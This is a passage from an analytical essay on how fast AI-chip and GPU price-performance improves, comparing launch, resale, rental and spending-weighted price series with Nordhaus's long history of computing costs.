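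The whole catalogue improves faster than the best-value or the fastest chips because of the budget cards, which lower the average in year 0, lower it less in year 3 and are gone by year 6. The geometric mean across all chips rises 4.9-fold, from 2 to 9.8 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while the best chip gains only fourfold.

Either catching up or going off sale is enough for the budget card to make the doubling time fitted to all chips shorter than that of the running best. If the card had stayed on sale and reached 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar in year 6, the fit to all nine chips would give 2.6 years. If it had stayed on sale but only kept pace with the gaming card, at 1, 2 and 4 billion, the fit would give 3.2 years, longer than for the running best.

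In logarithms, the growth rate of the typical chip's price-performance equals that of the best chip's plus the rate at which the gap between them closes. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, the growth rate is 0.282 a year for all GPUs and 0.235 for the monthly winners. Over 15 years, the difference of 0.047 adds up to 0.70, a factor of about 2 (e^0.70). If the monthly winners are a fair guide to the best value available, the typical GPU's disadvantage halved between 2006 and 2021. For example, if the typical GPU in 2006 offered a quarter of the best price-performance, the typical GPU in 2021 would have offered half.

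The typical chip can improve faster than the best one only until it catches up, so this gain is temporary, like the gain from laboratories switching to better chips. Even the 2.46-year trend may therefore be too fast for a long forecast.

The fastest chips do not consistently improve faster or slower than the rest of a list. Among Nvidia's data-centre chips, the fastest of each year gained speed more quickly than the others. In Epoch AI's general list, the fastest GPUs of each month improved more slowly, with speed doubling every 2.69 years, compared with every 2.31 years for all GPUs.

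### Which buyer each trend describes

The running best suits a buyer who can use any chip, such as a researcher with thousands of small, independent calculations to run. This buyer would never choose chip B or H in the invented catalogue, so improvements in the weak cards don't matter to them. The running best also reflects the buyer's option to keep buying an old chip until a better one appears, which a list of monthly winners may not. The main weakness of the launch-price version is that it keeps an old chip at its original price, though chips often become cheaper after launch.

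A running best meant for buyers should include only chips for sale. In 2024 and 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered about 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, roughly 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI calculated the TPU's figure from what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Google was not selling the chips to outsiders at the time. A running best that included the TPU would therefore reflect a cost available only to Google.

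A laboratory that trains one large model across thousands of chips must also pay for each chip's place in a server, network connections, power and cooling. Suppose these cost a fixed amount per chip in the invented catalogue. In year 6, the gaming card and the data-centre chip are equally good value when that amount is $1,000. Above $1,000, the data-centre chip is better value, even though it offers less than half as much speed per dollar of chip price. The break-even amount is also about $1,000 in years 0 and 3.

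Spending figures suggest that large buyers favour the fastest chips. According to Epoch AI, more than half of the roughly $60 billion spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 went to the GB300, and less than 3% to the TPU v6e. The trend for the fastest chip of each year is therefore closer to what a large laboratory faces, but it leaves out costs other than the chip's price. If those costs stayed at $3,000 per chip in the invented catalogue, the fastest chip's speed per dollar of total cost would double every 2.5 years, compared with 3.8 years on chip price alone, because each new chip spreads the same $3,000 over more speed.

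Real costs per chip change over time. For example, the maximum power rating of Nvidia's best chip each year rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for leading data-centre GPUs includes some of these costs, because its prices include each chip's share of the server cost.

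## Trends fitted to prices charged after launch

GPU prices keep changing after launch. Shops discount older GPUs when new ones arrive, and a shortage can push a GPU above its launch price years after its release.

The same percentage discount on every chip would not change a trend's slope. The slope changes only if the percentage gap between launch and market prices is wider at one end of the period than at the other.

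### How one price change alters the slope

Suppose chip A goes on sale in year 0, chip B in year 3 and chip C in year 6. At launch they offer 10, 20 and 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar, a doubling every 3 years. An analyst records the best offer on the market once a year and fits a log-linear trend. The result depends on what happens to prices two years after a chip's launch:

| Price change | Best offer in years 0 to 6 (billion FLOP/s per dollar) | Doubling time (years) |
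|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 40 | 3.1 |
| A is 30% cheaper from year 2 | 10, 10, 14, 20, 20, 20, 40 | 3.3 |
| B is 30% cheaper from year 5 | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 29, 40 | 2.8 |
| B is 50% dearer in year 5 | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 13, 40 | 3.6 |
| B and C are 50% dearer in years 5 and 6 | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 13, 27 | 4.6 |

The first result is slightly above 3 years because the best offer improves in steps and the analyst checks only once a year. A discount on an early chip lengthens the doubling time by raising the starting price-performance, while a discount on a late chip shortens it. A shortage in the last two years lengthens the doubling time by half, although the chips are the same in every row.

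A running best would hide the shortage in year 5, but a series of current offers can get worse.

### Nine years of online shop prices

For its 2020 study, AI Impacts scraped 38,138 past prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking site. The prices date from 2011 to early 2020 and apparently came from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. AI Impacts matched each card to its peak speed in the TechPowerUp database and converted the prices to 2019 dollars. It used each price only for the date listed, because it could not tell how regularly Passmark recorded prices.

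Some cards appeared briefly at very low prices. Spot checks suggested that these were single cards or tiny batches, which would make no difference to a large buyer. AI Impacts therefore divided the FP32 data into ten-day windows, discarded the 5% of prices with the lowest cost per FLOP/s in each window, and kept the lowest of the rest. Each window had about 120 prices on average, so the filter typically removed about six.

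Both a straight line and an exponential curve fitted the results fairly well. AI Impacts chose the exponential because earlier progress in computing had followed one. On that curve, the cost of FP32 speed fell about 13% a year, or tenfold in 17 years (95% interval 16.3 to 18.1). Price-performance therefore doubled about every 5.1 years (4.9 to 5.4).

The price per unit of GPU performance rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributed to people buying graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. To check how much this affected the trend, it fitted the data up to the end of 2016 separately and found that the price fell tenfold in about 16 years, a doubling time of 4.8 years for price-performance. The mining boom therefore explains little of the slow pace.

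The same check for FP16 is harder to trust. AI Impacts reports that the cost of FP16 speed fell about 14% a year in 2015 and 2016, a rate it says would yield a tenfold fall in about 8 years. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall would take about 15 years, and a tenfold fall in 8 years would require a drop of about 25% a year, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Two years is also a very short period for fitting a trend.

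Cryptocurrency mining pushed up GPU prices again after AI Impacts' data ended. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), an index of used-card prices that began in February 2021, found a very strong correlation between eBay prices and the profit from mining Ethereum. Nearly every card in the index became cheaper when those profits dropped in mid-2021. A market-price series that stopped a few months before that drop would have ended on inflated prices and shown slower improvement in price-performance.

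AI Impacts checked its Passmark prices against a Kaggle dataset of 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs from 2013 to 2018, gathered from three price-comparison sites. Some of the Kaggle prices were plainly wrong. For example, the dataset listed cheap FirePro S7150 cards in 2014, two years before that card came out. The Passmark prices looked roughly like a subset of the Kaggle ones, which is some evidence that they were real.

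The check gave less support for the slope. The Kaggle data alone showed a tenfold fall in about 12 years (a doubling time of 3.6 years), and the two collections combined showed one in 16 years (a doubling time of 4.8 years). AI Impacts considered the Kaggle figure untrustworthy, and the Kaggle data also cover a shorter period.

### Why shop prices gave a slower trend than launch prices

In AI Impacts' data, the best price-performance to date at launch prices doubled every 3.8 years, or every 4.1 years when the fit started in 2011, as the shop-price data does. The later start date therefore explains only part of the gap between 3.8 years and the 5.1 years found with shop prices.

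Most of the rest probably comes from a discount on one card. In March 2011 the best offer in the Passmark data was AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which had dropped from $259 at launch to $184.90. AI Impacts confirmed that the card's other recorded prices had also dropped below $200. The discount brought the lowest market price to about $0.10 per billion FLOP/s, compared with $0.135 at launch prices.

A price that starts at $0.10 and falls 13% a year reaches about $0.03 after nine years. The lowest launch price in early 2020 was also $0.03, so the two series seem to have ended at about the same level. The market-price series started lower, so its price-performance had to double only every 5.2 years. This estimate uses only the end points but is close to the fitted 5.1 years.

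AI Impacts preferred the slower figure because it thought market prices were closer to what people paid, and because launch prices don't reflect existing GPUs getting cheaper. These are sound reasons for using it to describe the past, but weaker ones for using it to forecast. If discounts on older cards shrank between 2011 and 2020, that slowed the market-price trend only while it was happening. Unless discounts keep shrinking, price-performance should later improve at about the same rate whether it is measured with market prices or launch prices.

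### The faster result from 2017

AI Impacts' 2017 study also used market prices from Passmark, yet its 95th-percentile series doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12 years. The study also collected launch prices from Wikipedia, which gave a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, a range that includes the Passmark result.

The 2017 study's data ended before the mining boom, but that explains only about 0.3 years of the difference between the two studies, because the later study still found a doubling time of 4.8 years for the period up to 2016. The rest must come from the choice of cards and the measure of speed. The 2017 study used benchmark scores, which can improve faster than peak speed.

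Errors in the data could also account for some of the difference. Grace (2017), introducing the earlier study on the AI Impacts site, described conflicting figures everywhere and warned that noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress, or about a threefold gain. If price-performance doubled every 3.7 years, it would improve only about threefold over six years of data.

### Resale prices of data-centre chips

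The Passmark prices come from consumer shops. Post-launch prices for data-centre chips are scarcer, and the available ones point in opposite directions.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) collects 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 chips, dated from 2015 to 2023. It lists purchase prices from after launch for two Nvidia chips. The K80's price fell from $5,000 at its release in late 2014 to $3,700 in 2016, and the A100's fell from $15,000 in 2020 to $12,500 in 2022.

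To spread a chip's cost over its life, Cottier and colleagues assumed that its value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. They took this rate from Epoch AI's 2023 trend in launch price-performance. The rate would be correct if old chips always became cheap enough to match the price-performance of new ones, in which case market prices and launch prices would give the same doubling time. But an A100 kept 83% of its price after two years, rather than the 52% expected at that rate, so by 2022 it offered less performance per dollar than the trend for new chips.

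Very old chips lose value much faster. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a system out of used parts, including 128 of Nvidia's V100 chips from 2018. The V100 launched at $10,000. They paid $215 for each one in May 2024 and $170 in July 2024, and the price had fallen to about $60 by March 2026. Their figures give the following values for 16-bit arithmetic:

| Chip | Price used by Cao and colleagues | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
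|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16GB | $60, used | 125 | 2,083 |
| A100 40GB | $1,900, used | 312 | 164 |
| A100 80GB | $5,800, used | 312 | 54 |
| H100 | $18,500, used | 989 | 53 |
| B200 | $75,000, an eighth of a new server | 2,250 | 30 |

The oldest chip offers about 70 times as much speed per dollar as the newest. The V100 offered 12.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar at launch, and its price-performance has since doubled every 1.1 years with no change in the hardware. A market-price trend that includes V100s would therefore show very fast progress.

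That progress would mean little to a developer of large models. The 128 V100s have 89% of the combined peak speed of eight B200s, but when Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters, the V100s produced only 4% as many tokens (pieces of text) per second. The V100s did far better with a model small enough for each copy to need only a few chips. The GPUs also made up only about a third of the system's $22,000 cost. Discarding the lowest 5% of prices would not remove the V100, since its price is real and applies to large batches.

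Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to eBay prices for the V100 and A100:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, τ sets how long the price takes to fall substantially, and β sets how sharply the fall speeds up with age. For the 40GB A100, Cao and colleagues found τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66, which gives a price of about $2,000 in March 2026 and about $850 six months later. The curve cannot produce a rising price. Its nearly perfect fit (R² above 0.999) probably reflects a small number of data points. Cao and colleagues had no bulk prices for a chip's first three to four years, when data centres still use most of the units.

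In June 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in China, to as much as $82,000. Chinese buyers face export controls, so this is weak evidence about prices elsewhere, but it shows how much a trend could depend on where the prices come from.

The B200's resale price also rose, reaching 158% of its launch price in September, about a year after shipments began, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in a Chinese news report, 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). That cuts the chip's speed per dollar by 37%. If launch price-performance doubles every two years, the increase cancels about 16 months of progress.

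The H100's price has moved both up and down. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for up to $50,000 when they were scarcest in mid-2024, while the retail price stayed between $25,000 and $40,000. Less than two years later, at the $18,500 reported by Cao and colleagues, the chip offered 2.7 times as much speed per dollar as it had at $50,000.

### Rental prices fell and then rose

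Rental prices are easier to follow than resale prices because several companies publish them regularly. In the winter of 2025–26, they seemed to support a prediction that old chips would lose their value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* noted that the hourly price of an H100 had fallen about 70% from its peak of more than $8. It argued that each new generation lowers what anyone will pay for the previous one, especially where electricity is limited and newer chips do more work per watt.

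Rental prices had already stopped falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, based on monthly surveys of more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It attributed the rise to growing demand for AI services and to more expensive memory chips, which led server makers to raise prices and some operators to delay new purchases. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

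Prices kept rising after March. 정's Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives figures from the trading platform Ornn for August and September. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, lists cloud companies' advertised prices in September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares paid and advertised prices in October.

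| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn cloud price | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn cloud price | 정 |
| September 2026 | $2.00–3.50 | Advertised, specialist clouds | *AquiLLM* |
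| September 2026 | $7–11 | Advertised, largest clouds | *AquiLLM* |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices | EconoTimes |

Only rows with the same kind of price are directly comparable. The contract price rose 38% in five months, and Ornn's price rose 22% in one month.

Rental price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its hourly price. At Ornn's September prices, an H100 offered about 300 trillion FP16 operations per second for each dollar of hourly rent. A B200, which is a generation newer, rented for $6.75 an hour and offered about 330 trillion, only 11% more. Nine months earlier, in December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and offered about 470 trillion, so even the B200's September figure was about 30% lower.

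Some of that drop may come from comparing two companies' indexes, since the two October figures in the table differ by 29%. But the rise in contract prices also suggests a drop, and B200 rental prices kept climbing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the chip at $9.52 an hour in late November, which works out to about 240 trillion.

### Asking prices and private deals

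Most post-launch prices are asking prices. AI Impacts had no record of how many cards were available at each price, or of what companies paid for bulk orders. Its data also probably came only from American websites.

Advertised rents can also differ from what customers pay. According to SemiAnalysis, most rental business takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Cloud companies set a fixed price for short-term rentals and change it only occasionally, often after contract prices have moved. A chart of advertised prices is therefore flat for long periods, then jumps. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, which could be well below the public price, so they used the advertised price for a three-year commitment as the closest substitute for negotiated prices.

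Some newer sources include prices from actual deals. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes that combine advertised prices with surveys of contracts. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported a new marketplace in July that could eventually provide a record of purchase prices.

The gap between advertised and paid prices probably narrows during shortages, when sellers have less reason to negotiate, and this changes the slope of the fitted trend. For example, if advertised prices imply a doubling every 3 years over nine years, but large buyers got 30% off at the start and nothing off at the end, price-performance at the prices they paid doubled only every 3.6 years.

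## Averages weighted by what buyers spent

In 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that weights each chip model by how much buyers spent on it, instead of counting every model equally. It covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Sales estimates before 2023 are sparse, and those after 2025 are incomplete.

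### The average dollar

For each quarter Q, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the total price:

P(Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × nᵢ) / Σ (pᵢ × nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in the quarter, pᵢ is the chip's price in 2025 dollars, and TPPᵢ is its total processing performance, which puts chips with different number formats on one scale. Spending on chip i is Sᵢ = pᵢ × nᵢ, and total spending is S, so the formula can also be written as

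P(Q) = Σ (Sᵢ / S) × (TPPᵢ / pᵢ)

This average weights each chip's price-performance by the chip's share of total spending. The number of units bought affects a chip's weight only through the amount spent on them.

The next table shows the calculation for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI gives each chip's price-performance relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Chip | Relative price-performance | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Product |
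|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

The average dollar bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 (139.8 / 60.12). An H100 offers about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar (990 trillion FP16 operations per second × 16 bits / $26,000). The average is therefore about 1.4 × 10¹², which matches the figure Epoch AI reports.

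If the six rows counted equally, the average would be 2.96. The Trainium2 and the TPU v6e would together have a third of the weight, although they accounted for only 5% of the spending.

### A flat start and a steep climb

Applying the same calculation to all twelve quarters gives the series below. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Total spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share | Average price-performance (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
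|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | 0% | 0.94 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

A log-linear fit to the series gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% bootstrap interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. In nominal dollars, the growth rate is 45%.

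Few individual quarters grew at a rate close to 49% a year. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024 and that performance per dollar roughly doubled each year after that. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Growth had slowed sharply by the last quarter of 2025, when the average rose by only 2.5%. Blackwell chips already accounted for most of the spending by then, so buyers had less left to shift to them.

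The flat start has two main causes. The H100 took over from the A100 during 2023 but was only about 27% better value at the prices Epoch AI assumes. The "other" group, which includes several Google chips that rank as very good value, also fell from 31% to 13% of spending. As a result, the average dropped in the second quarter of 2023 even though the figures for the A100 and H100 both rose slightly.

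The other cause was a US rule limiting exports to China, which Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker relative of the H100, to comply with. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for 8% to 11% of spending in each quarter from early 2024 to early 2025. Without it, growth up to mid-2024 would have been about 14% a year.

The changeover to Blackwell was probably sharper than the table suggests, because Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the database assumes a constant rate of sales within each one. The split between chips comes mostly from Nvidia's comments to investors, such as its statement that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its data-centre compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025.

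### When the mix of purchases changes

A list of chips records an improvement as soon as a chip is released. Epoch AI's list gives release prices and specifications for more than 180 AI chips, but not how many of each were sold. In the last quarter of 2024, the GB200, a Blackwell chip, offered nearly twice the H100's performance per dollar, but it accounted for only 20% of spending, while the H100 and H200 accounted for 51%. An average weighted by spending reflects Blackwell's advantage only as buyers shift their spending to it, so it better measures how much computing power the industry got for its money.

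An average weighted by spending also rises when buyers shift to chips with better price-performance, even if no chip improves. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the average rose from 1.29 to 1.60. If every row in Epoch AI's table had kept its 2024 price-performance, the shift in spending alone would have raised the average to 1.62. The GB200's price-performance rose only from 1.72 to 1.73, because of the inflation adjustment.

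Some of these shifts reflect technical progress, because buyers can move to a better chip only after someone has designed it. Others don't, such as the one in April 2025, when the US government stopped sales of the H20 and so removed a poor-value chip from the mix. In the quarter before the ban, the average was 1.60 with the H20 and would have been 1.75 without it.

If buyers in the last quarter of 2025 had moved a tenth of all spending from the GB200 to the TPU v6e at Epoch AI's prices, the average would have risen by 18% with no new hardware. Such a switch can happen only once, like the laboratories' move from average GPUs to the best ones.

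The average can also fall for reasons unrelated to the hardware. If demand exceeded the supply of the best-value chips and buyers turned to worse-value ones, price-performance would drop by this measure even though the list of available chips had not changed.

### Whose price counts

Epoch AI uses one price per chip for all quarters, except for the H100/H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The prices cover the chip or the module that carries it, but not the rest of the server. The series leaves out later discounts and shortages on other chips, so it can't reflect price swings like those in the resale and rental markets in 2026.

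The underlying ranges come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its sales database:

| Chip | Price range | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| H100/H200 in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | Nvidia's customers |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | AMD's customers |
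| TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | Google |
| Trainium2 | About $4,000 | Amazon |

Google and Amazon are in the last column because they design their own chips and mostly use or rent them out. Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, an American chip company that handles the physical design and orders production. To estimate the price, Epoch AI adds up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

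price = production cost / (1 − margin)

A TPU v6e costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to make. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,750 to make sells for about $4,400, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of $4,100. Nvidia's gross margin on GPUs is about 75%, so its customers pay around four times the production cost.

These rules make Google's chips look like much better value than they would to an outside buyer. Google paid $4,100 for the TPU v6e. If it had sold the chip at a 75% gross margin, the price would have been $16,400 and the relative price-performance 1.47, below the GB200's 1.76.

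But the rules barely affect the growth rate. A fit to only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately (the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) gives growth of 48% a year, compared with 49% for all chips. Nvidia's share of spending is so large that its chips almost entirely determine the trend.

That could change when outside sales of TPUs enter the data. Google has begun selling the chips directly to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay. The newest TPU in the data, the v7, performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. It costs Google about $12,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100, so it offers about five times as many of these operations per dollar. If outside customers paid $24,000, they would get half as many operations per dollar as Google does, and the average could drop because the mix of buyers had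 changed.

The growth rate depends much more on the H100's price in 2023, when most of the spending went to that chip. Epoch AI's figure of $30,000 is uncertain. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the GPUs in an eight-chip server cost about $24,000 each, though Epoch AI found no other report of that price and doubted that anyone could get it without buying the whole server. If H100s had cost $24,000 in all three years and buyers had spent the same amounts, the average would have started higher and grown about 40% a year, doubling about every 2 years.

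Nvidia's own statements leave the average price uncertain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100 generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's reported revenue gives about $126 billion for the same chips, or around $30,000 each. Some of that revenue may come from server parts or from a cheaper chip, the L40, that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

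Prices and sales volumes are also linked in the model, because Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing revenue by price. In January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a coding error that had set Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices too high. The correction produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. The final prices therefore depend partly on Nvidia's sales figures.

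Mistakes about less popular chips change the average far less. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. The old estimate would have raised the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about 1.5%.

### From 30% to 49% a year

Epoch AI earlier used Rahman's 30% a year (a doubling every 2.6 years) as its headline figure, and gave the same rate when it introduced its hardware database. By November 2026, its dashboard showed 49% a year.

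Epoch AI changed its method as well as the dates, so hardware improvement did not speed up by that amount. The older figure includes each GPU's share of the cost of the server and of the links between chips. The newer figure uses the price of the chip alone, measures speed in TPP, adjusts for inflation with a different price index, starts in 2023 and weights by spending.

Weighting by spending may not be the main reason for the jump. Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The GB300 has about 200 times the TPP at 5.5 times the price in 2025 dollars, which gives it about 37 times the price-performance. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year, without any weighting. The match is partly luck, because the result depends on which two chips are compared. But it suggests that TPP and chip-only prices can produce the faster rate over a much longer period than 2023 to 2025.

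Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated on 18 November 2026, still gives the slower figure, a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and describes Blackwell as continuing that pattern. Its main example implies much faster improvement. The H100 of 2022 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which over six years is a doubling every 1.5 years. The example probably compares the two chips in different number formats, since the H100's advantage would be only about half as large on the TPP scale.

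## Long historical series that begin before GPUs

Some of the shortest published doubling times, between 1.5 and 1.7 years, come from series that begin with clerks, adding machines or the first electronic computers. Epoch AI listed three of these series beside GPU estimates in its 2022 survey, although they consist almost entirely of machines other than GPUs.

### How Nordhaus priced a computation

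William Nordhaus compiled the longest series. For the version in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus and nineteenth-century calculators to personal computers of 2006. The series starts with a clerk using pencil and paper.

No single test works for all of these, so he linked several measures of speed:

- Up to about 1944 he used the time a device took to add two numbers. Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition.
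- From the mid-1940s to the 1970s he relied on formulas that combine arithmetic speed, memory and word length, which is the number of bits a machine handles at once.
- From the 1980s he used benchmarks, which time a computer on set programs. The latest, SPEC, includes file compression, chess and fluid simulation.

One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

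The numerator estimates how many bits of information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, with additions counted seven times as heavily as multiplications. One unit is roughly the computing power of a clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80, a weighted average of 16.1 seconds. Five digits are about 16.6 bits, and a memory of one digit is 3.3 bits, so the numerator comes to 16.0 and the clerk scores almost exactly 1. The VAX 11/780, conventionally rated at one million instructions per second, scores about 150 million.

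Nordhaus's price includes more costs than the prices in most GPU studies. He charged each machine 10% of its purchase price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use, and added operating costs, but he left out software and network connections. A $1,000 computer therefore costs 10 cents an hour before operating costs. The main cost of hand calculation is the clerk's wages. A million units of hand calculation take a million seconds, or 278 hours, and cost $458 in 2006 dollars, or $1.65 an hour.

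The depreciation rate is a guess, set at 30% in Nordhaus (2001), *The Progress of Computing*, and at 20% in the 2002 revision. Lowering it from 30% to 10% halves the yearly capital charge for every machine, so it barely affects the slope.

### Growth by decade

Nordhaus fitted a line that can bend at fixed dates:

ln C(t) = a + b₀t + Σ bₖ · max(0, t − k)

Here C is the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit of computing power, t is the year, and k is 1945, 1955 and so on to 1995. The logarithmic growth rate in any decade is the sum of all the b's up to that point.

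| Period | Yearly fall in cost (log rate) | Doubling time of price-performance (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 |

The best-fitting date for the main break is 1944, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones. The average rate since 1945 is 45%, a doubling every 1.5 years.

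The rates for single decades are much less certain. In the 2001 version, which covered 107 devices, the slowest decade was the 1960s, at 19% a year. In the 2007 version, it was 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown happened or why.

The speed-up after 1985 also roughly coincides with the switch to benchmarks, so the change of measure may have caused it. Nordhaus tested for drift by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the linked index. Such close agreement after so many links supports the estimate of the total gain since hand calculation, but not how that gain is split between decades.

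### Do the restated figures match the originals?

In Nordhaus's 2001 paper, the cost of a million calculations on typical machines fell from $20,900 in 1940 to $0.000000043 in 2001. His abstract gives this as a compound gain of 55% a year in computing per dollar, which Epoch AI correctly restates as a doubling every 1.6 years.

The later versions are easier to misread. The 45% in the 2007 paper is a log rate, and treating it as a compound rate would give a doubling time of 1.9 years instead of 1.5. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, extended the series to 2012 and wrote that costs had declined 53% a year since 1940. Over 72 years, a literal 53% annual decline would reduce costs by more than 23 factors of ten, and a 53% log rate would reduce them by almost 17. His chart starts in 1850, yet its whole vertical axis covers only 16. The 53% must therefore be the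 compound annual rise in computing per dollar, which means that costs fell by about 13 factors of ten and computing per dollar doubled every 1.6 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a study of the computing needed to simulate a brain. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), it found that instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Epoch AI reports the equivalent doubling times as 1.7 and 2.3 years.

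Epoch AI's survey also lists a "CPU historical" trend of tenfold every 7.7 years, which it credits to AI Impacts. This trend repeats Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s result, so it adds no evidence. AI Impacts adopted that result because Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds of entries from before 1990, while the only alternative, a Wikipedia list of what a billion FLOP/s cost in different years, had two.

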